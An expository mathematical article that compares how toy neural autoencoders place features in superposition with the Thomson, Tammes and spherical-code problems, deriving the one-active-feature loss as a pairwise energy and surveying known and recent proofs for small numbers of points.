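# The Thomson problem and spherical codes as models of how neural networks place features in superposition

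## The toy autoencoder and the comparison with charges on a sphere

A layer of a neural network uses superposition when it stores more separate properties of the input than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known demonstration, using a very small network trained on random data. The directions along which the network stored properties often formed regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and square antiprisms (two squares, one above the other and twisted by 45 degrees). Some of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how equal electric charges arrange themselves when they repel one another and cannot leave the surface of a sphere. If the network's problem of arranging directions matches the Thomson problem, we could use known results about points on spheres to predict which arrangement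 a network should learn.

### Features, directions and interference

A layer with m neurons outputs m numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional space, called the hidden space. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph of a dog or a mention of Martin Luther King in a text. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition for real networks, and Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions without committing to any of them. In their small model, the features are the numbers that the experimenter feeds in, so the problem of defining them doesn't arise.

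Many researchers suspect that networks store features as directions. Feature i has a direction w_i in the hidden space, and when the feature takes the value x_i, it adds x_i w_i to the hidden point. The dot product of the hidden point with w_i reads the feature back. This works perfectly if the directions are all at right angles, but an m-dimensional space has room for only m such directions. If there are more than m features, some pairs of directions must overlap. The overlap t of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). When two directions overlap, an active feature adds an error, called interference, to the readout of the other.

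A network tolerates interference partly because it has far more to store than it has dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) in a hidden space of at most a few thousand dimensions. The four families of open language models they analysed all showed strong superposition.

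The other reason is that most features are absent most of the time. Very few sentences mention Martin Luther King, for example. Two features that are rarely active together can share space and rarely interfere. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The first adds +1 to the hidden number and the second adds −1, so a positive number means that the first is on and a negative one means that the second is on. The readout fails only when both are on and cancel. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the average squared error is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always reading the other as 0 gives an average of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below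 one half. At p = 0.05, the average squared error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. Two features stored in exactly opposite directions like this form an antipodal pair.

### The model

The network of Elhage and colleagues is an autoencoder: its task is to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a smaller space. The input x has n features. Each feature x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features are independent of one another in the basic experiments. A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns compresses the input to m numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

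h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the feature direction w_i. The ReLU, a standard ingredient of neural networks, replaces every negative number by zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The bias b is a list of n constants, one for each output. Written out for a single feature, the output is

x′_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from all the other features. If the model does not store a feature, the bias can output that feature's average value, which is a better guess than zero. A negative bias can also push small positive interference below zero, so that the ReLU outputs zero.

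Training adjusts W and b to make the weighted squared error as small as possible on average over the inputs:

L = average over x of Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. In the comparison with charges, all importances are equal and can be set to 1.

The loss depends on W only through WᵀW, the matrix of dot products between the columns of W. Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change the loss, so only their lengths and the angles between them matter. Rotating a set of charges on a sphere doesn't change their energy either, and this is the first reason to think of the columns of W as a set of points with some shape.

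Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU, and it never gained from superposition. For a closely related linear model they give a loss of this form:

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_j · w_i)²

The first sum, the feature benefit, falls as more directions approach length 1. The second penalizes interference, and because it squares the dot product, an overlap of −½ adds the same penalty as one of +½. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short proof that the linear model gains nothing from superposition when features are equally important, their values are symmetric around zero, and there is no bias. Compared with always outputting zero, the model lowers its loss by an amount proportional to the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW (the factors by which the matrix stretches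 space along its principal axes). No term of that sum can exceed 1, and at most m of the eigenvalues differ from zero, so the total is at most m. Representing m features on orthogonal directions of length 1 reaches that maximum, and spreading the weight over more features can at best match it. Sparsity does not change this, since it multiplies every arrangement's reduction in loss by the same factor.

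So the ReLU must do something that the linear model cannot, and a case small enough to work out by hand shows what.

### Three features in a plane

Take n = 3 and m = 2, and place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Every pair of feature vectors has an overlap of −½, and the bias is zero. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show how the same code can reconstruct some inputs perfectly and be useless on others.

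Suppose that only the first feature is active, with value 0.8. The hidden point is (0.8, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the output is (0.8, 0, 0), the same as the input. The linear version with these weights would output (0.8, −0.4, −0.4). The ReLU version recovers any value of any one feature in the same way, so two dimensions can carry three features without error when only one is active at a time.

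If all three features are active with the same value t, the hidden point is t(w₁ + w₂ + w₃), which is zero because the three directions sum to zero. The model then outputs three zeros. No other readout could recover t, because an input with no active features maps to the same hidden point.

Having two active features partly distorts the output. The input (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives dot products of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7, so the output is (0.5, 0.2, 0). Each active feature reduces the other's output by half of its own input value.

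Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often these cases come up. Suppose each feature is active with probability 1−S = 0.05, a setting Elhage and colleagues also used in some of their experiments. Inputs with one active feature are then 19 times as common as inputs with two, and all three features are active about once in 8,000 inputs. The triangle's average squared error is about 0.001. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the third gives an error of about 0.016, even when the bias supplies the dropped feature's average. If every feature is always active, dropping one is better, with an error of 0.083 compared with 0.5 for the same triangle.

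The ReLU breaks the symmetry between positive and negative overlaps. As long as only one feature is active at a time, a negative overlap causes no error, while a positive one still affects the output.

### How much of a dimension a feature gets

In the triangle, three features share two dimensions equally, so it is natural to say that each has two thirds of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues turned this into a measure that works for any set of directions, the feature dimensionality:

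D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

Here ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator is large if the model stores feature i strongly. The denominator adds up how much of every feature lies along the line of w_i.

A feature of length 1 at right angles to all others has D_i = 1/1 = 1, so it has a dimension to itself. In an antipodal pair of unit directions, each feature's dot product with its partner is −1, which squares to 1, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In the triangle, each of the two other directions contributes (−½)² = ¼, so D_i = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. A feature that the model ignores has D_i = 0.

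Shi and colleagues note that D_i is the same quantity that other work calls feature capacity, and that its total over all features can never exceed m. The triangle's three shares sum to 2 and the antipodal pair's two shares sum to 1, so both arrangements use all the dimensions available to them. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, combine the two arrangements in an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair along the axis perpendicular to that plane. The shares sum to 3 × ⅔ + 2 × ½ = 3. Groups that lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces are called orthogonal blocks, and features in different blocks don't interfere with each other.

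*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) prints the formula for D_i without the hat on ŵ_i, which can badly distort the score. Without the hat, a feature with a length of about a millionth, lying between two orthogonal directions of length 1, scores 1, as if it had a dimension to itself. With the hat, it correctly scores practically 0. Bal is still right to warn that D_i does not measure length. Doubling every column of W leaves every D_i unchanged, so judging how strongly a model stores a feature also requires looking at ‖w_i‖.

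### What the original paper claimed

The comparison with charges first appears in the paper's mathematical analysis. When features are very sparse, almost every input has at most one active feature. Inputs with none add only a penalty on positive biases to the loss, so Elhage and colleagues concentrate on the term from inputs with exactly one active feature. They describe this term as "vaguely similar to the famous Thomson problem in chemistry".

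"Toy Models of Superposition" then lists the assumptions that bring the autoencoder closer to the Thomson problem: all features are equally important, a fixed number of them have directions of length 1 while the rest have length 0, and every bias is zero. Under these assumptions the feature benefit is constant, so only the interference is left to minimise. This means placing a fixed number of points on a sphere so that a sum over pairs is as small as possible, as in the Thomson problem. Here, though, the sphere is in m-dimensional space, and each pair's contribution to the sum comes from the autoencoder's loss instead of Coulomb's law of electric repulsion. The paper therefore describes a generalized Thomson problem with "a slightly unusual energy function".

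The paper's later section on the shapes uses stronger wording, saying that with identical, independent features the model is "essentially solving a variant of the Thomson problem". Much of the support for this claim comes from the square antiprism, an obscure solid known mostly from the shapes of molecules, where it appears because it solves the Thomson problem for eight charges. Finding it in a neural network looks like more than a coincidence, but this is a different and weaker kind of evidence than the algebra, since two different cost functions can share a best arrangement.

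Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. In their closing discussion they expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks, but called the geometric results much more uncertain. Later writers have repeated the comparison more often than these reservations. Bal, writing in July 2026, mentions in passing that arrangements of several features are "structurally analogous" to the Thomson problem, and leaves their full geometry out of scope.

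Electric charges repel each other at every distance, even from opposite ends of the sphere. In the triangle above, features 120 degrees apart did not interfere with each other until two of them were active at once. An energy that is zero over half of the sphere is quite different from Coulomb's, and training may also break the assumptions of zero bias and equal lengths. How often does the Thomson solution for a given number of points match the arrangement that the autoencoder should learn? When it doesn't, does the solution to some other problem about points on a sphere match instead?

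## Three problems about points on a sphere: Thomson, Tammes and spherical codes

J. J. Thomson posed his problem in 1904, while developing a model of the atom in which electrons sit inside a ball of positive charge. Physicists soon abandoned the model, but in 1998 Stephen Smale included a version of the problem in a list of 18 challenges for the 21st century. Closely related problems also involve spreading points out, but in slightly different senses. Whether they all have the same solution depends on the number of points, so a match between a network's arrangement and a Thomson solution can be strong evidence or almost none.

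### Charges that repel at every distance

Put N equal charges on a sphere of radius 1, at the unit vectors y₁, …, y_N. Their Coulomb energy, leaving out physical constants, is

E = Σ_{i<j} 1/‖y_i − y_j‖

Distance here is measured in a straight line through the ball, not along its surface. For unit vectors with overlap t, ‖y_i − y_j‖² = 2 − 2t, so each pair adds 1/√(2 − 2t) to the energy. This is 0.5 for opposite points, 0.58 at 120 degrees, 0.71 at a right angle and 1 at 60 degrees, and it grows without limit as the points approach each other. Because it always increases with t, moving two charges further apart always lowers the energy between them.

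Two charges settle at opposite points and three form an equilateral triangle around the sphere's centre, like the three features in a plane described above. For larger numbers, physicists and mathematicians have mostly relied on computer searches, and an experiment now supports their results. idw's *A 120-year-old puzzle made visible in a helium droplet* (2026), a University of Innsbruck press release, describes how Paul Scheier's team charged tiny droplets of superfluid helium and let gold atoms collect around the charges, leaving the gold behind when the helium evaporated. In 25 droplets with 5 to 36 charges, the gold patterns closely matched the computed optima.

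Coulomb's law is only one choice of repulsion. Raising the distance to a power s gives a whole family, the Riesz energies:

E_s = Σ_{i<j} 1/‖y_i − y_j‖^s

The Thomson problem is the case s = 1. A larger s makes the repulsion steeper, so close pairs matter more relative to distant ones. As s shrinks to zero, the problem becomes maximizing the product of all the distances. For negative s, the aim is to maximize a sum of positive powers of the distances, such as the sum of the distances themselves at s = −1.

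The best arrangement spreads the points out only when s is above −2. At s = −2, the sum of the squared distances equals N² − ‖y₁ + … + y_N‖², so every arrangement whose vectors sum to zero is equally good, even if the points are unevenly spread. Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Energy Minimization for Eight Points on the Sphere*, recall from older work that below −2 the best arrangement puts all the points at two opposite ends of the sphere.

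### Keeping the closest pair apart

At the other end of the family, s is very large. If one pair is at distance 1 and another at distance 1.1, the closer pair contributes 1.1 times as much energy at s = 1 and nearly 14,000 times as much at s = 100. If d is the smallest distance in an arrangement, E_s is at least 1/d^s and at most N(N − 1)/2 times that. The s-th root of E_s therefore approaches 1/d as s grows, so in the limit, minimizing the energy means making d as large as possible.

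The Tammes problem is to place N points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. Equivalently, it is to fit N equal round caps on the sphere without overlap and make them as large as possible. The Dutch botanist Pieter Tammes raised the problem in 1930 in a study of the pores on pollen grains.

A spherical code is a set of points on a unit sphere, in any number of dimensions, whose pairwise cosines are all at or below a stated bound. Finding the lowest possible bound for a fixed number of points is the Tammes problem. One can instead fix the bound and ask how many points fit. With a bound of ½, which keeps the points at least 60 degrees apart, the answer is the number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size. Isaac Newton and David Gregory disputed whether this number was 12 or 13 in three dimensions, and Newton's answer of 12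 was not proved until 1953. Phillips, Jankowski and colleagues (2012) calculate in *Self Assembled Clusters of Spheres Related to Spherical Codes* that 13 balls fit if their radius is at most 0.9165 of the central ball's.

This definition uses the signed cosine, so two opposite points are the best possible pair in a spherical code. A separate literature covers packings of lines through the origin. Since a line has no preferred end, these packings use the absolute value of the cosine, and the largest absolute value between any two vectors in a set is the set's coherence. Two opposite vectors are the worst possible pair by this measure because they lie on the same line.

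For six directions in three dimensions, the two criteria have very different best arrangements. The octahedron has its points at both ends of three perpendicular axes. Its largest signed overlap is 0, but its coherence is 1 because opposite points have an overlap of −1. The best packing of six lines uses the six long diagonals of an icosahedron, and any two of these lines have an absolute cosine of 1/√5, about 0.447. Taking one end of each diagonal gives six directions with a much lower coherence than the octahedron but a higher largest signed overlap.

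The linear toy autoencoder corresponds to a packing of lines because it penalizes the square of each overlap between features, whatever its sign. Adding a ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless, which suggests spherical codes instead.

### Where the answers differ

The two problems have the following solutions on the ordinary sphere for small N. The overlap of the closest pair is in brackets after the pair's angle.

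| N | Thomson solution | Closest pair | Tammes solution | Closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | equilateral triangle | 120° (−0.500) | same | 120° (−0.500) |
| 4 | regular tetrahedron | 109.5° (−0.333) | same | 109.5° (−0.333) |
| 5 | triangular bipyramid | 90° (0) | many, from triangular bipyramid to square pyramid | 90° (0) |
| 6 | regular octahedron | 90° (0) | same | 90° (0) |
| 7 | pentagonal bipyramid | 72° (0.309) | one point and two staggered triangles | 77.9° (0.210) |
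| 8 | square antiprism | 71.7° (0.314) | flatter square antiprism | 74.9° (0.261) |
| 12 | regular icosahedron | 63.4° (0.447) | same | 63.4° (0.447) |

**Five points.** The triangular bipyramid has a point at each pole and three points evenly spaced around the equator. Its Coulomb energy is 6/√2 + 3/√3 + ½, or about 6.475. The Tammes problem doesn't require the even spacing. Phillips and colleagues describe a continuum of equally good solutions, all with two points at the poles and the other three anywhere on the equator, as long as they are at least 90 degrees apart. At the end of the continuum, those three occupy three corners of a square, and the five points form a square pyramid, which is an octahedron with one point missing.

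Coulomb's law slightly favours the bipyramid end of this continuum. The square pyramid with the lowest Coulomb energy has its base about 14 degrees below the equator and an energy of 6.484, which is 0.14 percent above the bipyramid's. As s increases, the repulsion gets steeper, and the pyramid becomes the lower-energy arrangement at s ≈ 15.048.

The pyramid has lower energy at large s because it can be adjusted to have fewer close pairs. The bipyramid has six pairs at exactly 90 degrees. The pyramid with its base on the equator has eight, four between the apex and the base and four along the sides of the base. Lowering the base by a small height h moves the apex away from the base points by an amount proportional to h, but shortens the sides only in proportion to h². At large s, a slight lowering therefore makes the apex pairs contribute almost nothing to the energy and barely affects the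 side pairs. This leaves the pyramid with four close pairs, compared with six in the bipyramid.

For seven points, the Thomson solution has one point at each pole and five around the equator. Neighbours on the equator are 72 degrees apart, while each pole is 90 degrees from all five. The Tammes solution increases the smallest angle to 77.9 degrees. It has one point at a pole, three in a ring 77.9 degrees from that pole, and three in a ring 133.5 degrees from it. The second ring is rotated by 60 degrees relative to the first, so that each of its points lies below a gap. Twelve pairs of points are then 77.9 degrees apart. Charges in this arrangement would have an energy of 14.510, compared with 14.453 for the Thomson solution.

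**Eight points.** The solution to both problems is a square antiprism, not a cube. Twisting a cube's top face and then adjusting the distance between the two squares gives this shape. Kryvonos and colleagues prove that a square antiprism is the only solution, apart from rotations and reflections, for every Riesz energy with s above −2.

The proportions depend on s. If the squares lie at heights √a and −√a, two neighbouring corners of the same square have overlap a. Coulomb's law gives a ≈ 0.314, so the squares are about 1.12 apart. The Tammes solution has a = (2√2 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.261 and squares about 1.02 apart, which makes the shortest distance between corners of different squares equal to the side of each square. In the Thomson version the sides are shorter, with neighbours in a square 71.7 degrees apart and the nearest points in different squares about 80.2 degrees apart. Under Coulomb's law,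 the energy is 19.675 for the Thomson antiprism, 19.725 for the Tammes antiprism and 19.741 for the cube.

All these energies produce a square antiprism, so the shape alone cannot show whether the one that Elhage and colleagues found matches Coulomb's law better than the others. Its proportions could show this if someone measured the overlaps within and between the two squares.

Eleven points, like five, can be kept no further apart than a set with one more point. Phillips and colleagues note that removing a point from the icosahedron therefore solves the Tammes problem for eleven. In the best arrangement of eleven charges found by computer search, the charges instead spread into the gap left by the missing point, although this brings the closest pair down to 58.5 degrees apart.

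### Arrangements that are best for any such repulsion

The triangle, tetrahedron, octahedron and icosahedron solve both problems. A short argument shows why the exact law of repulsion makes no difference for the triangle and tetrahedron.

The squared length of y₁ + … + y_N cannot be negative, and expanding it shows that the overlaps of all the pairs add up to at least −N/2, so their average is at least −1/(N − 1). Let φ(t) be the energy of a pair with overlap t, and suppose that φ never decreases as t increases and is convex (its graph never curves downwards). By convexity, the average energy of the pairs is at least the energy at their average overlap, which is at least φ(−1/(N − 1)) because φ never decreases. In a regular simplex (a triangle for N = 3, a tetrahedron for N = 4, and so on), every overlap is exactly −1/(N − 1). Its average energy therefore equals this lower bound, and no other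 arrangement can have less energy. An m-dimensional space can contain a regular simplex of up to m + 1 points.

In *Universally Optimal Distribution of Points on Spheres*, Henry Cohn and Abhinav Kumar (2007) extended this idea to larger sets. They call an arrangement universally optimal if it minimizes the energy for every completely monotonic function of the squared distance. Such a function is never negative, its first derivative is never positive, its second derivative is never negative, and the signs keep alternating for all higher derivatives. The condition is simpler in terms of the overlap t, where φ(t) and all its derivatives must be zero or positive. The function 1/distance^s meets this condition for every positive s.

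Higher derivatives come into it because the proof replaces the straight line behind the convexity argument with a polynomial. Suppose that an arrangement has k different overlaps t₁, …, t_k. There is a polynomial H of degree at most 2k − 1 that has the same value and the same slope as φ at each of them. Elsewhere the two differ by

φ(t) − H(t) = φ^(2k)(ξ)/(2k)! · (t − t₁)² ··· (t − t_k)²

where φ^(2k) is the derivative of order 2k and ξ is some number in the range of possible overlaps. The squares are never negative, so if that derivative isn't either, H stays below φ and touches it only where needed. The energy computed with H is then a lower bound on the true energy, and the two agree for the arrangement in question. It remains to show that the arrangement minimizes the energy computed with H.

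Cohn and Kumar do this for arrangements that are spread evenly enough. If the points have k different overlaps, the average of any polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1 over the points must equal its average over the whole sphere. The octahedron has two different overlaps and meets this condition for degree 3, and the icosahedron has three and meets it for degree 5. The cube also has three, but its averages match only up to degree 3 instead of the required 5.

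The universal optima include the regular simplex, the icosahedron and the cross-polytope, whose 2m points lie at the ends of m perpendicular axes (an octahedron when m = 3). On a circle, they include the regular polygon with any number of points. Any completely monotonic repulsion would therefore arrange five points on a circle as a regular pentagon, so a pentagon learned in a two-dimensional hidden space is no reason to prefer Coulomb repulsion.

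Five, seven and eight points on the ordinary sphere have no universal optimum, because no single arrangement minimizes every Riesz energy. The best arrangement of five points switches at s ≈ 15.048, the best arrangement of seven has changed shape by the Tammes limit, and the height of the antiprism formed by eight points changes with s.

The condition also excludes some simple potentials. Squared overlap, t², fails because it decreases as t rises from −1 to 0. A potential that is zero for all negative overlaps and positive for others fails too, even if it never decreases. Completely monotonic functions are analytic, meaning that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere, so one that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. A potential that fails the condition may still have the same optimal arrangement, but Cohn and Kumar's theorem doesn't guarantee it. The simplex argument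 covers more potentials, since it needs only a convex φ that never decreases.

### Which solutions have proofs

A computer search that keeps finding the same arrangement does not prove that the arrangement is the best. For the Tammes problem, mathematicians have proofs for 3 to 14 points and for 24. For the Thomson problem, until 2026 they had proofs only for 2 to 6 points and for 12. Of these Thomson arrangements, all except the 5-point one are universal optima.

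*The 5-Electron case of Thomson's Problem* (Schwartz, 2010) gives a computer-assisted proof that, for five points, the triangular bipyramid is the unique minimum for Coulomb's law and for s = 2. T. W. Melnyk, O. Knop and W. R. Smith observed in 1977 that the minimum switches to the square pyramid at larger s. *Five Point Energy Minimization 6* (Schwartz, 2024) is one part of a seven-paper series that proves this.

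The cases of seven and eight points were hard to prove because bounds based on pairs of points are too weak. Such a bound cannot rule out some lists of distances that no set of points on a sphere can have. For seven charges, it is about 0.4 percent below the true minimum, according to WATTBA's *Tien AI-agents leveren in vijftien uur een computerbewijs voor een puzzel* (2026), a Dutch news report. Considering three points at a time rules out many of these lists, because the three overlaps among three unit vectors constrain one another.

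Kryvonos and colleagues started their solution of the eight-point problem with a polynomial that lies below the energy function and touches it at the antiprism's four overlaps. They then used a three-point bound due to Cohn and Jeechul Woo to write the difference between any arrangement's polynomial energy and the antiprism's as a sum of nonnegative terms. A computer found suitable terms for 111 ranges of s that together cover 0 to 124, and for five more that cover −2 to 0. Above 124, the repulsion is so steep that every candidate must lie very close to the Tammes solution. The energy is strictly convex near that solution, so there can be only one minimum there.

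The main ideas of the proof came from an AI model, GPT-6 Astra. The three mathematicians simplified the proof and had it checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify step by step. The original proof needed more than 90 pages of mathematics and a huge computation, and they cut the computation by over 99.9 percent to make the check feasible.

A proof for seven followed within weeks. WATTBA reports that Hung Tran of Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gave the problem to ten AI agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5, which produced a 17,895-line Lean proof in about 15 hours. The proof sorts all arrangements by the pair of points closest to being opposite, since the bipyramid's two poles are exactly opposite. If no pair is nearly opposite, the energy is clearly too high. The proof divides the remaining arrangements into smaller groups until only those close to the bipyramid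 are left, and a more precise estimate covers those. Lean and a second, separately built checker both accepted the proof. The second checker rejected a version in which Tran had changed a single number.

Shen (2026), in *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson*, reached the same result by a different route. For an arrangement X, let D(X) measure how far its 21 squared distances are from the bipyramid's, by adding up the squares of the differences. Shen first shows that any arrangement that could match or beat the bipyramid must lie in a certain region, and then that everywhere in this region

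E(X) − E(bipyramid) ≥ D(X)/4000

The right-hand side is never negative, so no configuration has lower energy than the bipyramid. A configuration can equal the bipyramid's energy only if D(X) = 0, which means it has exactly the same distances. The inequality also gives a lower bound on how much any departure from the bipyramid raises the energy.

Kryvonos and colleagues list further 2026 proofs for 9, 10 and 32 charges. The entries for 9 include a Lean proof that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra generated under the direction of A. Karthigeyan. P. Graham and K. Xie each have an entry for 10. Claude Fable 5.1 generated the proof for 32, also checked in Lean, under the direction of Kim DongGyu. The smallest number of charges still without a listed proof is 11.

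### Beyond the familiar cases

Kryvonos and colleagues disproved Cohn and Woo's conjecture that a square antiprism minimizes the energy of eight points under every completely monotonic potential. Their counterexample adds an extremely steep repulsion at short range to a very gentle one at long range. Under this potential, raising two opposite corners of the upper square and lowering the other two gives a lower energy than any square antiprism has.

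A hidden space can have more than three dimensions, where much less is proved. In *Uniform electron gases*, Agboola, Knol and colleagues (2015) searched for Thomson solutions on the sphere in four-dimensional space, using at least 1,000 random starting arrangements for each number of charges below 50. They found the regular simplex for five charges and the cross-polytope for eight, both of which are universal optima. Six charges formed two triangles and ten formed two pentagons, in each case lying in perpendicular planes. In terms of features, these polygons are orthogonal blocks.

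For ten points in four dimensions, the best arrangement depends on the potential. The two pentagons have a Coulomb energy of 31.441, slightly lower than the 31.454 of the Petersen code, which is made from the midpoints of the ten edges of a regular simplex. But the Petersen code is better by the Tammes criterion, because its largest overlap is only 1/6, compared with 0.309 for the pentagons. A third arrangement, the five corners of a simplex and their opposites, is worse than the pentagons under Coulomb's law and worse than the Petersen code under the Tammes criterion. Yet Cohn found a completely monotonic potential, φ(t) = (1 + t)³ + (1 + t)¹⁴/300, for which it has lower energy than both.

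Universal optima avoid this dependence, but they are rare, so for most combinations of n and m, predicting the arrangement requires knowing the energy function. Brandon Ballinger, Grigoriy Blekherman and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental Study of Energy-Minimizing Point Configurations on Spheres*, ran large computer searches for more universal optima. They found evidence for just two new ones, with 40 points in 10 dimensions and 64 points in 14 dimensions, and evidence that there are no others with 64 points or fewer.

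## From reconstruction loss to an energy between points

The energy of a set of charges is a sum over pairs, but the autoencoder's loss is an average over inputs. When an input has many active features, their interference adds up in ways that a sum over pairs can't express. The comparison with charges therefore has to start from inputs with a single active feature, for which a sum over pairs is enough.

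### Sorting inputs by the number of active features

Each feature is active independently with probability 1−S, so exactly k of the n features are active with probability

C(n, k) (1−S)^k S^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. Elhage and colleagues group the inputs in this way and write the expected loss as

L = S^n L_0 + S^(n−1) (1−S) L_1 + S^(n−2) (1−S)² L_2 + … + (1−S)^n L_n

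Here L_k adds up the average loss for every possible choice of k active features, so it already includes the factor C(n, k).

When no feature is active, the hidden point is the origin and output i is ReLU(b_i), so L_0 = Σ_i ReLU(b_i)². As S approaches 1, the weight on L_0 approaches 1, the weight on L_1 shrinks in proportion to 1−S, and each later weight is smaller again by a factor of about 1−S. If no bias is positive, L_0 is zero, so L_1 determines which arrangement is best.

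How close S has to be to 1 depends on the number of features n, because the average number of active features, n(1−S), has to be small. Inputs with two active features are (n−1)(1−S)/(2S) times as common as inputs with one. For three features with 1−S = 0.05, this ratio is 1/19. Elhage and colleagues used 400 features when they studied the shapes, and at the same sparsity an average of 20 of those are active. For two-feature inputs to be a tenth as common as one-feature inputs, 1−S would have to be about 0.0005.

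Orthogonal blocks relax this condition because each output depends only on the features in its own block, so the loss splits into a separate loss for each block. If a model stores its features as triangles in mutually orthogonal planes, each triangle has exactly one active feature 19 times as often as it has two, however many triangles there are. Elhage and colleagues similarly argue that L_1 matters more relative to the later terms when each feature interferes with only a few others.

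### From one active feature to an energy

Suppose that only feature i is active, with value x. Output i should equal x and is ReLU(‖w_i‖² x + b_i). Every other output j should be zero and is ReLU((w_i · w_j) x + b_j). Squaring the errors, averaging over x and summing over i gives the one-active loss:

L_1 = Σ_i ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(‖w_i‖² x + b_i))² dx + Σ_{i≠j} ∫₀¹ ReLU((w_i · w_j) x + b_j)² dx

The first sum is the feature benefit term, which is small when the model reproduces each feature well. The second is the interference term, a sum over pairs of features. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) worked out both integrals for arbitrary biases in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using data in which exactly one feature is active in each sample.

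The integrals become very simple under the four assumptions that Elhage and colleagues make: equal importance, a fixed number r of stored features, length 1 for each of those and 0 for the rest, and zero bias. A stored feature then reproduces its own value exactly, so its benefit term is zero. A dropped feature always gives an output of 0, which costs ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/3. For the interference, x is never negative, so ReLU(tx) = x max(0, t), and the integral is max(0, t)²/3. Altogether,

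L_1 = (n − r)/3 + (1/3) Σ_{i≠j} max(0, t_ij)²

The sum counts each pair of stored features twice because feature i disturbs output j and feature j disturbs output i. When r is fixed, the first term is constant and only the second depends on the arrangement. The second term is the "slightly unusual energy function" of the original comparison.

A convenient unit of energy is 1/3, the loss from dropping one feature. In this dropped-feature unit, a pair with overlap t has energy 2 max(0, t)², so two features 60 degrees apart have an energy of half a unit. Chen and colleagues give a loss of 0.06667 for five features in a plane, with four stored as two antipodal pairs and the fifth dropped. This agrees with the value of 1/3 for a dropped feature, because their loss is an average over the five possible active features and one fifth of 1/3 is 0.06667.

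The 1/3 is the average of x² for uniformly distributed values. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be very natural. As long as the biases are zero, using another distribution of positive values changes only the size of the unit.

### What the assumptions hide

When features have unequal importances, an error in output j has weight I_j, so a pair of features i and j adds (I_i + I_j) max(0, t)² to the loss. This term depends on the sum of the two importances, whereas the energy between two electric charges depends on their product. A stored feature of zero importance therefore still repels an important one, because it disturbs the important one's output, while a charge of zero exerts no force on its neighbours.

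Training determines how many features are stored as well as how they are arranged. When five features form a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.309. All other overlaps are negative and add no loss. Each of the ten ordered pairs of neighbours adds 0.309², or about 0.0955, for a total loss of 0.955. Storing four features as two antipodal pairs and dropping the fifth gives a loss of exactly 1. The two losses are almost equal, but a comparison between arrangements of a fixed number of points would leave out the second option.

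In larger models, the number of stored features can change smoothly with the size of the hidden space. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the autoencoder on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features. When the hidden space was small, the features split into a group with nearly equal, substantial lengths and a group with lengths close to zero. This is quite close to the assumption about lengths. But the group of longer features grew as they added dimensions, until it included every feature.

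The assumption of length 1 is exact only if no overlap is positive. Let all n features be stored with the same squared length a, and let E be the arrangement's energy at length 1. The cost in dropped-feature units is

n(1 − a)² + a²E

If a is slightly below 1, the added error is proportional to (1 − a)², while the interference falls in proportion to 1 − a. The loss is lowest at a = n/(n + E), where it equals nE/(n + E). For the pentagon, a is about 0.84 and the loss falls from 0.955 to 0.80. Since nE/(n + E) increases with E, shortening all features equally never changes which arrangement is best for a given n, but shortening them unequally can. Dropping a feature is the extreme case of unequal shortening.

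The zero-bias assumption rules out using a negative bias to remove small positive interference. Trained networks do this, and Elhage and colleagues say this is why their trained pentagons do not lie exactly on the unit circle.

The restriction to one active feature is probably the simplification that leaves out the most. Negative overlaps add nothing to L_1, but they increase L_2 by reducing the outputs of both active features, as in the triangle. In the main experiments of Guo and colleagues, 50 of the 10,000 features are active on average, so an input with exactly one active feature would occur about once in 10²⁰ inputs. L_1 therefore has practically no influence on the loss, even though the features are sparse (S = 0.995).

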